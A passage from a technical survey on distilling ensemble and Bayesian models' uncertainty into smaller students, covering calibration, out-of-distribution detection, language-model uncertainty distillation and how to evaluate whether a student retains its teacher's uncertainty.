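| Laplace, YouTube | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Laplace, Yahoo | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The students kept nearly all of the teachers' accuracy. Neither the Dirichlet nor the softmax student was consistently better calibrated. The Dirichlet student had the lower ECE on three of the four datasets with the BayesPE teacher, while the softmax student had the lower ECE on three of the four with the Laplace teacher.

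The largest improvement was on Yahoo, where the BayesPE teacher was badly calibrated. It was right 59% of the time, but its NLL was 2.17, hardly better than the 2.30 from giving all ten topics equal probability. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would have been just as badly calibrated. Neither student's loss uses labels, but Nemani and colleagues stopped training when the NLL on the labelled training data no longer improved, and kept the best version, so the labels helped select the student. On Yahoo, training stopped after one epoch. Nemani and colleagues attribute the students' advantage to this early stopping and to the regularising effect of the Dirichlet.

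On YouTube, the Dirichlet student's ECE was three times its teacher's, probably because the student was underconfident. Its precision ranged only from about 2 to 12. Since no parameter can fall below one, its confidence could be at most 80% at a precision of 5 and 11/12, or 92%, at a precision of 12, but its predictions were right 90% of the time. When Nemani and colleagues tried fixed precisions instead, the ECE was lowest at a precision of about 100. The ECE also fell from 9.7% to 4.8% when the student received a prompt of average weight instead of the teacher's highest-weighted prompt.

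They also tested fixed precisions with the Laplace teacher. Setting the precision to five times the number of classes for every input reduced the ECE from 1.9% to 0.3% on SST2 and from 2.1% to 1.8% on YouTube, but raised it on the other two datasets. Each result comes from a single run. Still, a precision that is the same for every input cannot show which inputs are unfamiliar, so good calibration is little evidence that a Dirichlet student has learned a meaningful precision.

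### When the student detects unfamiliar text better than its teacher

Nemani and colleagues tested OOD detection with the BayesPE teacher and students for Amazon reviews, using the other three datasets as OOD text. The AUROC values below are in per cent, and the last two columns give average uncertainty on the OOD texts.

| OOD text and model | AUROC, total | AUROC, knowledge | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
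|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, teacher | 40 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SST2, Dirichlet student | 82 | 82 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| YouTube, teacher | 86 | 89 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| YouTube, Dirichlet student | 96 | 90 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Yahoo, teacher | 90 | 92 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Yahoo, Dirichlet student | 100 | 95 | 2.07 | 0.08 |

On SST2, the teacher was usually more certain about film reviews than about the product reviews, which were supposed to be familiar. A student that copied the teacher faithfully would also have scored about 40%, and the softmax student scored 45%. The Dirichlet student's 82% must therefore come from its own training and output layer.

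The teacher's low score may be reasonable. BayesPE does not fine-tune the model, and it used Amazon reviews only to set this teacher's prompt weights. Film reviews are not obviously harder for the teacher, since BayesPE classified them almost as accurately as product reviews in the main test. The student was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, and its greater uncertainty about film reviews may reflect that narrower training. This uncertainty could be useful information about the student, but it did not come from the teacher.

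The student's uncertainty was also divided differently from the teacher's. On YouTube comments, its total uncertainty was more than twice the teacher's, but its knowledge uncertainty was lower, at 0.03 against 0.08. Knowledge uncertainty made up about a third of the teacher's total and about a twentieth of the student's. For an evenly divided two-class prediction, a knowledge uncertainty of 0.03 corresponds to a precision of about 16, compared with 2 for a flat Dirichlet. In effect, the student's outputs for these unfamiliar comments were those expected for familiar but ambiguous ones. The "one plus" output may contribute to this, because it limits a two-class Dirichlet's knowledge uncertainty to 0.19, while the teacher's can reach 0.69.

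The perfect score on Yahoo is weak evidence of OOD detection. Yahoo has ten classes, so total uncertainty can reach 2.30, while for two-class Amazon reviews it cannot exceed 0.69. The student's average on Yahoo was 2.16, so almost any Yahoo question would have higher total uncertainty than any Amazon review. YouTube is a fairer test, and there the student's knowledge uncertainty detected OOD text about as well as the teacher's, even though its values were much smaller.

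### Bayesian teachers with softmax students

In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) distil a Bayesian language model into an ordinary softmax classifier. The teacher is Llama 3.1 8B with BLoB adapters, which they sample ten times for each prediction, and the student learns the average. Training on soft targets was unstable at first, so the loss starts by emphasising the teacher's most probable answer and gradually moves to the full distribution. On small datasets, they also add paraphrases of the training questions.

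Across six commonsense datasets, the average ECE was 12.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.6% for the teacher and 4.3% for the student. Running BLoB once with its average weights, which needs no distillation, gave 9.1%. The student therefore kept the benefit of averaging predictions, most of which was lost when the weights were averaged instead.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar questions by training the models on one set of science questions and evaluating them on others. All values are percentages.

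| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, student | ECE, ordinary | ECE, teacher | ECE, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, hard | 81.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 14.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| School science, easy | 86.8 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| College chemistry | 45.8 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 32.5 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| College physics | 42.4 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 12.8 | 15.7 |

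The student kept most of the improvement in calibration but was less accurate than both other models on all four tests. Because the student has a softmax output, these results concern only the average prediction.

The teacher's output probabilities are not always the best target. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that answered algebra problems with 74.5% average confidence but 44.7% accuracy. A student trained on those probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A small classifier applied to the teacher's internal activations was much better calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student trained on its outputs had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. The activations evidently contained information about doubtful questions that was missing from the output probabilities.

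### Training on one answer

A language model can't list a probability for every possible paragraph, as a classifier can for every class. The standard way to distill free text is therefore to sample one answer per prompt from the teacher and train the student to write it. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) study how this affects the variance in one student's answers and the variance between separately trained students.

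Suppose a teacher answers a question with A half the time and B half the time. A student that memorises one sampled answer will always repeat it. If we train many students on separate samples, about half will always answer A and the rest B. Their average prediction is still (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69, but each student's own entropy is zero. The teacher's uncertainty now appears only as disagreement between students, so someone who trains a single student cannot observe it.

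Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, a 2019 language model, into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. When they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, the student's answers varied less than the teacher's. They also prove that if the entropy of the students' average prediction is no higher than the teacher's entropy, then the students' average entropy is no higher either. Using the variance of sentence embeddings in place of entropy, they found that the condition held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

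The theorem applies to any training method that meets the condition, so it doesn't show that single answers cause the narrowing. A single sampled answer is a noisy but unbiased example of what the teacher would write, so a student that saw many similar prompts could still learn to answer A half the time. Narrowing is most likely when the student memorises answers or the dataset has few similar prompts. In a separate experiment, 20 students learned from the same fixed set of teacher answers, and the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

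Cui and Pei propose two remedies, which are easiest to explain for a model that predicts a number. Averaging uses the mean of k teacher responses as the target, which reduces its variance from σ_T² to σ_T²/k. Variance weighting also includes k of the student's own predictions, and gives the teacher's mean the weight

w_T = (1/σ_T²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_S²)

where σ_S² is the student's variance. The student's mean gets the remaining weight, and the variance of the combined target is

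(1/k) σ_T² σ_S² / (σ_T² + σ_S²)

Suppose one teacher response has a variance of 4, the student's prediction has a variance of 1, and all errors are independent. Averaging four teacher responses reduces the teacher's variance to 1. Combining one teacher response with the student's prediction, using weights of 0.2 and 0.8, gives a variance of 0.8.

A low-variance target can still be inaccurate. If the teacher's average is 10 and the student's is 7, the weighted target is 7.6, so a consistent but mistaken student would mostly learn from its own mistake. Averaging also removes the spread from the target, as mean distillation does.

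For language models, the simplest extension is to train the student on several separate answers to each prompt. With five answers, the students' average similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353, and variance weighting raised it to 0.365. Cui and Pei also measured how well the variability of the student's answers to each prompt tracked the teacher's. The R² rose from 0.07 with one answer to 0.15 with five and variance weighting, but a student fine-tuned on the reference answers, without a teacher, also reached 0.15. The variance between students did not fall either. It was 0.015 with one answer and 0.017 with five. Using more answers and variance weighting clearly improved the students' answers, but these results are weak evidence that it transferred the teacher's uncertainty.

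### Using disagreement between small students

Differences between students can also be useful if one runs several of them. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, estimate the knowledge uncertainty of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from six smaller students. Let q_k be the next-token prediction of student k, q̄ the students' average and p the average prediction of the large model under small random changes to its weights. A second distilled model approximates p. The estimate is

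average of KL(q_k ‖ p) = average of KL(q_k ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the students' disagreement, and the second is their shared deviation from the large model. When all the students trained on the same data, their disagreement almost vanished, even when they had started from different weights. Training them on separate parts of the data prevented this.

For students of three billion parameters solving school mathematics problems, using separate data reduced the error of the uncertainty estimate from 0.317 to 0.204, measured against a reference from three copies of the large model with random noise in their weights. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.92 with or without separate data, and 0.88 for students without distillation. The AUROC for detecting wrong solutions was 78.4% with distillation, 78.5% without it and 78.2% for a method that runs the large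 model repeatedly. Distillation therefore improved the size of the estimates much more than their usefulness for finding errors.

These students have fewer parameters, but the method needs seven forward passes, six by students and one by a large model. Park, Yeom and colleagues estimate that this takes 42% less computation than three passes of the large model if the students have one billion parameters each, and 8% more if they have three billion.

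### Predicting the spread of free-text answers

A Dirichlet needs a fixed list of classes, which free text does not have. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with vectors from an embedding model, which gives answers with similar meanings nearby vectors. For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model writes 32 answers. A small network then learns to predict the distribution of their vectors from the language model's internal state at the end of the question, before the language model starts to answer.

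The predicted distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, so it can have separate peaks for competing answers. The network has between 0.6 and 10 million parameters, compared with 3 to 8 billion for the language models. It works alongside the language model, so the method avoids generating the 32 answers but doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

The student's uncertainty score is −ln ∫ q(z)² dz, where q is the predicted density at vector z. Unlike the usual entropy, it has an exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians. If one peak splits into two equal peaks of the same width that hardly overlap, the integral halves and the score rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Moving the peaks further apart then barely changes the score. The teacher's score is the standard deviation of the 32 vectors, which keeps growing as the peaks move apart, so the two scores do not measure quite the same thing.

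Phillips and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted which answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and exam questions (MMLU) were wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over seven language models, in per cent. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, which another model identifies by comparing the answers in pairs. A probe is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input.

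| Method | Computation per question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 answers and about 1,000 comparisons | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| Teacher, standard deviation of answers | 32 answers | 69.9 | 64.7 |
| Distilled mixture | One pass | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | One pass | 75.9 | 62.8 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | One pass | 77.1 | 67.9 |

The student performed about as well as its teacher, and slightly better on trivia. Phillips and colleagues suggest the student has this advantage because the teacher's score is zero whenever all 32 answers are the same, even if they are wrong, while the student can still assign some uncertainty based on similar questions. Both probes did better than the student, so a probe is the better choice for someone who needs only a warning about wrong answers, especially if correctness labels are available.

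The mixture's density can also be used to score a particular answer. This score distinguished the model's own answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of 90% to 99%, but distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 52% to 62%. The density mostly reflects how likely the model is to give that kind of answer to the question, so plausible mistakes score almost as high as correct answers.

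Zhao and colleagues train a language model, the student, to write several solutions in one response. They sample many solutions from the original model and use the share that reach each final answer as targets for a small network that assigns probabilities to the student's solutions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 15.4% when a single solution was treated as fully confident. The student's ECE was 8.1%, compared with 9.5% for three independent samples and 4.3% for a hundred. On harder competition problems, the student's ECE was 28.1%, compared with 11.9% for a hundred samples. The student needs only one call, but on MATH-500 its response averaged 1,058 tokens, compared with 825 for one ordinary solution and 2,669 for three.

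These tests all use single questions. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, and its actions can change the situations it has to judge. A smaller student makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it may reach states where the teacher's confidence is a poor guide to the student's chance of success. According to the September 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, researchers have barely tested whether calibration transfers to smaller agents.

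## Testing whether a student has kept its teacher's uncertainty

A student can be as accurate as its teacher and still be unsure about quite different inputs. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticises studies that treat a retained accuracy score as evidence that the student has retained everything else. For uncertainty, three properties need separate tests:

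- Calibration: the student's confidence matches its accuracy.
- Ranking: the student gives unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones.
- Fidelity: the student's uncertainty agrees with the teacher's, input by input.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes how closely a student's probabilities match its teacher's from how well calibrated the student is.

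### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose half the familiar inputs are clear and half are ambiguous. The teacher classifies 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the ambiguous ones correctly, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each half. Three students predict the same classes as the teacher but differ in their uncertainty.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
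| Confidence, clear inputs | 95% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Confidence, ambiguous inputs | 65% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Knowledge uncertainty, clear inputs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge uncertainty, ambiguous inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge uncertainty, near OOD | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge uncertainty, far OOD | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| ECE | 0% | 0% | 14.5% | 12% |
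| AUROC for OOD detection | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with teacher | 1 | undefined | 0.6 | 1 |

Student A is perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time overall, but its uncertainty is the same for every input, so it is useless for detection. The Brier score reflects part of this problem. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, then averages over inputs. Like NLL, it is a proper scoring rule, and it needs no bins. The teacher scores 0.275 and student A scores 0.320 (lower is better), although both have an ECE of zero.

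Student B detects every OOD input, but it reverses the teacher's uncertainty ranking within the familiar inputs and within the OOD inputs, so the correlation in each group is −1. Its overall correlation of 0.6 comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. Fidelity must therefore be calculated separately for the familiar data and for each OOD set.

Student C ranks the inputs in exactly the same order as the teacher, but it is overconfident and its knowledge uncertainty is twice the teacher's. With a threshold of 0.05, the teacher would answer the ambiguous inputs and student C would refer them to a person. A rank correlation does not detect this, so it should be reported with the average difference between the two models' values.

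Phillips and colleagues used such a rank correlation to check the small networks that predict the spread of a language model's answers. They compared each student's uncertainty with the teacher's on 1,000 trivia questions. Across language models and student settings, higher fidelity was associated with better detection of wrong answers (correlation 0.65). The worst students, notably those of Qwen3-4B, had fidelity near zero. Phillips and colleagues advise measuring fidelity on held-out data before using a student.

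We should not expect a student's uncertainty estimates to reach a correlation of 1 with those of a real ensemble, because the ensemble's own estimates are noisy. Splitting the ensemble's members into two halves and correlating the two halves' estimates gives a rough idea of how high a correlation the student can reach.

High fidelity is also not always desirable, because a faithful student copies its teacher's faults. Wang therefore distinguishes harmful losses from acceptable ones and from intended corrections of the teacher. Fidelity is most useful for explaining why a student did well or badly on the other two tests.

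### Models to compare with the student

| Control | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Single network of the student's size, trained on labels | Whether distillation helped at all |
| The same network after temperature scaling | Whether a much cheaper correction gives the same calibration |
| Mean student | Whether learning the spread helped, beyond learning the average |
| Teacher | How much the student lost |

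Studies omit the temperature-scaled network more often than any other control. Neither the 2019 experiments on photographs nor the 2021 experiments on ImageNet included one, so their lower calibration errors do not show that distillation is worth the extra training for calibration alone. Temperature scaling barely changes how a network ranks inputs, so it is a much weaker alternative to distillation for OOD detection.

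The controls should also have access to the same data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a recent calibration method that uses a small set of unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures. They also gave these images to the older methods, and found that the newer methods designed for changed data were not necessarily better than simple ones. Likewise, if a distribution student has auxiliary images in its transfer set, the mean student it is compared with should have them too, because the images alone can improve calibration, as they did on CIFAR-100.

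### How much of the teacher's advantage the student keeps

With these controls, one can express the student's result as a share of the teacher's improvement over a single network:

retention = (student − single) / (teacher − single)

The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences change sign. For ECE on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, the formula gives (11.8 − 21.3) / (9.8 − 21.3), or 83%. The table adds two OOD detection results, which use knowledge uncertainty for the teacher and the Dirichlet student. The first and last rows come from the earlier version of *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, and the middle row comes from Malinin and colleagues.

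| Test | Single | Teacher | Mean student | Dirichlet student | Retention, mean | Retention, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ECE | 21.3 | 9.8 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 45% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN, AUROC | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 | −14% | 64% |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-O, AUROC | 50.7 | 62.7 | 48.4 | 53.2 | −19% | 21% |

The first figure would be 80% if calculated with the later version's ECE of 12.1% for the Dirichlet student. A negative retention means the student did worse than a network trained without a teacher.

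The two OOD ratios mix different uncertainty measures. A single network gives no estimate of knowledge uncertainty, so its score uses entropy, while the scores of the teacher and the Dirichlet student use knowledge uncertainty. If all three use total uncertainty, retention is 74% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on ImageNet-O. Splitting the gain into two steps is more informative, and the table gives the gains in percentage points of AUROC.

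| Step | CIFAR-100, teacher | CIFAR-100, student | ImageNet-O, teacher | ImageNet-O, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the single network to total uncertainty | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| From total to knowledge uncertainty | 6.0 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 1.2 |

The second step depends on the spread of the predictions, which is the reason for using a Dirichlet student. The student kept 53% of that gain on CIFAR-100 but only 15% on ImageNet-O.

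Retention is unreliable when the teacher is hardly better than a single network. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data, LSUN as the OOD data and total uncertainty as the score, the AUROC was 67.5% for a single network, 69.7% for the ensemble and 69.6% for the student. Retention was therefore 95%, but the student's AUROC varied by about ±1.4 points between training runs, and that variation alone could put retention anywhere from 32% to 159%. Reporting the raw scores and their variation alongside the ratio is safer.

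Retention can exceed 100%. It was 128% for ECE on ordinary ImageNet validation images, where both students were better calibrated than the ensemble. This means the students were not copying the ensemble's confidence exactly.

### Choosing the unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs that show familiar classes in a new way, such as a sketch of a dog, belong in a separate test from inputs that show classes the model has never learned. Sketches still have correct labels, so they can test accuracy and calibration as well as ranking. An animal that is not on the model's list has no correct label, so ECE reduces to average confidence.

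The test should include new classes that are similar to the training data and others that are very different from it. House numbers are easy to distinguish from photographs of animals, so a student that scores well on them may still miss a new species of animal. The very different classes are worth including because a student may have learned nothing about regions far from its training data, as happened with the artificial spirals.

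Auxiliary training data can leak into the test even when no image appears in both. Malinin and colleagues trained a Prior Network on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as its OOD examples. It detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 100.0%, but on LSUN it scored 59.5% with knowledge uncertainty and 63.7% with total uncertainty, both below an ordinary network's 67.5%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, so the network probably learned to recognise that collection.

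Averaging over the OOD sets would have hidden the problem. With knowledge uncertainty, the Prior Network averages 79.8% over CIFAR-100 and LSUN, and the ensemble averages 74.1%. Evaluations should therefore report results for each set separately and include at least one test set from a source unrelated to the auxiliary data. The test sets should not be used to choose the temperature, the loss weights or when to stop training.

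Simple properties of the inputs can also produce good scores. In the study of grammatical correction, sentence length scored nearly as well as an ensemble's uncertainty, so it is worth calculating the AUROC of length, image brightness or file size before attributing a good score to the student's uncertainty estimates.

A severity sweep applies the same change, such as blur, at increasing strengths. Accuracy should fall and uncertainty should rise as the change grows stronger. On ImageNet-C, the mean and Dirichlet students were equally well calibrated on the original images, but the Dirichlet student had the lower ECE at the highest levels of corruption. However, sweeps use artificial corruptions, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on these may not hold for changes that occur naturally, such as a hospital buying a new scanner.

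### Calibration when the data change

A correction fitted to familiar data can make a student's confidence less accurate on unfamiliar data. Suppose a two-class student has 80% confidence on familiar inputs and is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 0.63 corrects this by raising its confidence to 90%. The same temperature also raises a confidence of 60% on an unfamiliar input to 66%, even if the student is only guessing there.

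Dale, Li and colleagues found this kind of harm in practice in *When Active Learning Fails* (November 2025). They trained ensembles to predict properties of materials, leaving out all compounds containing fluorine to serve as the OOD data. For formation energy, the average error of a single network rose about 30-fold, from 0.036 on familiar test compounds to 1.091 on fluorine compounds. They adjusted the uncertainty to match the errors on the familiar compounds and applied the same adjustment to the fluorine compounds.

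Calibrating on familiar data sometimes improved the OOD estimates and sometimes made them worse, and the method that worked best on familiar compounds did not always work best on unfamiliar ones. The study used regression models without distillation, so its results cannot be used to predict what will happen to a Dirichlet student. They do show that a low calibration error on familiar data does not guarantee a low error on unfamiliar data.

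Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms, tissue slides and wildlife photographs, and tested them under realistic changes in the data, such as a different scanner or location. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data improved calibration on the changed data most. For ensembles, calibrating each member before averaging and leaving out the unrelated images worked better. Improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data, so test results should include both.

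The study included no distilled students, which are single networks that imitate an ensemble, so it is unclear which advice applies to them. One could calibrate the ensemble members before distillation, then try calibrating the student with and without unrelated images. Kim, Kim and colleagues report that students of calibrated teachers had lower ECE and steadier confidence when the data changed. On familiar data, though, their method had the highest ECE of the four they compared.

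### Testing the uncertainty in use

The most direct test is to use the student's uncertainty for the decisions it is meant to inform, such as which predictions to reject. Malinin and colleagues measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if every error has higher uncertainty than every correct answer and 0% if the order is random. On CIFAR-100, a single network scored 72.5%, the mean student 73.1%, the distribution student 73.7% and the ensemble 75.0%. The distribution student kept 48% of the ensemble's improvement over the single network, and the mean student kept 24%. The comparison is fair because all four used the highest class probability, but the single network's score varied by about a point, which is large compared with the ensemble's total improvement of 2.5 points.

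A dialogue system is a more demanding case because the uncertainty affects what the system does next. *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that help people find hotels and restaurants. One network, the tracker, estimates what the user wants, and another, the policy, selects the response. If the tracker passes on high uncertainty about the price range, the policy can ask the user again.

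Ten trackers were trained on random subsets of the data and distilled with the proxy loss. The ECE was 15.1% for a single tracker, 6.8% for the ensemble, 7.5% for the mean student and 7.1% for the Dirichlet student. Retention was 92% for the mean student and 97% for the Dirichlet student. A single tracker took about 78 milliseconds per turn, and the ensemble took 768.

Then they trained policies with and without the uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of successful conversations with a simulated user and with real people, who had about 550 conversations with each system. The policies that received total or knowledge uncertainty also received the tracker's confidence.

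| Tracker | Uncertainty given to the policy | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | None | 78.67 | 48.99 |
| Single | Confidence | 83.25 | 67.05 |
| Mean student | None | 82.25 | 64.09 |
| Mean student | Total uncertainty | 86.83 | 68.25 |
| Dirichlet student | None | 83.75 | 66.25 |
| Dirichlet student | Knowledge uncertainty | 85.17 | 71.61 |

In conversations with real people, the system built on the Dirichlet student succeeded 66.25% of the time without uncertainty estimates and 71.61% with them. In simulation, the mean student with total uncertainty did best. Van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that the simulated user was rarely ambiguous, so there was little data uncertainty to separate out.

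The largest gain in the trial with people came from giving the policy a single tracker's confidence, which required no distillation. This raised success by 18 points, almost to the level of the mean student with total uncertainty. The Dirichlet student's success rate was about three points higher than the mean student's. Van Niekerk and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a simple comparison of the two rates puts it at only 1.2 standard errors. The trial also had no Dirichlet student with confidence alone, so it does not isolate the value of knowledge uncertainty. Still, the trackers all identified the user's wishes in 51% to 52% of turns, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have concluded that the choice between them hardly mattered.

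Active learning is another test, with random selection as the control. Dale and colleagues added the OOD compounds with the highest uncertainty to the training data and measured how quickly the predictions improved. For the formation energy of fluorine compounds, random selection did as well as selection by uncertainty, or better, until they had added about a fifth of the available compounds. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor made almost no difference because it doesn't change the order of selection.

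When the student is an agent, it has to be tested on whole tasks that it carries out itself, since it may reach situations that its teacher would not. Training the student on situations it has reached itself might improve its calibration, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found no study that had tested this.

Wang suggests that every distillation study include a short Distillation Loss Statement. It would name the intended use, the main score, the teacher's other important abilities, the difficult data used to test them, and the losses the researchers accept and why. How much loss is acceptable depends on the intended use, since a calibration error that is harmless in a photo album may be dangerous in a clinic. Writing most of the statement before running the tests would make it harder to choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

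### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking but high ECE on familiar data | Overconfident teacher, or a Dirichlet mean that has moved away from the ensemble's average | Soften the teacher before distillation; fit the student's temperature on held-out labels |
| Low ECE on familiar data but high ECE on changed data | Calibration used familiar data only | Add a few unrelated images to the calibration data, then check both errors again |
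| No better than the mean student on any test | Ensemble members agree on the transfer set | Add blended, held-out or auxiliary inputs; train the members on different subsets |
| Low knowledge uncertainty far from the training data | Transfer set contains nothing from those regions | Add unlabelled inputs with the teacher's predictions on them |
| Higher uncertainty than the teacher's on OOD inputs, in a similar order | Dirichlet too simple for the members' predictions | Choose a new threshold for the student; use a richer output only if the values themselves matter |
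| Near-perfect AUROC on one OOD set and near chance on another | Test data resemble the auxiliary data | Test on unrelated sources; widen the range of auxiliary data |
| AUROC well below 50% | Score depends on length, scale or class overlap, or training failed | Compare other uncertainty measures; check accuracy first |
| High fidelity but poor OOD detection | Teacher's disagreement is a poor sign of unfamiliarity | Change the teacher before changing the student |
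| Good OOD detection but fidelity near zero | Student has learned a different signal from the teacher's | Test on more OOD sets; do not interpret the score as the ensemble's disagreement |
| Unstable training or accuracy below a single network's | Very large gradients from classes with probabilities near zero | Use the proxy loss, or start at a higher temperature |
| Retention changes greatly between runs | Teacher is barely better than a single network | Train more students and report the raw scores |
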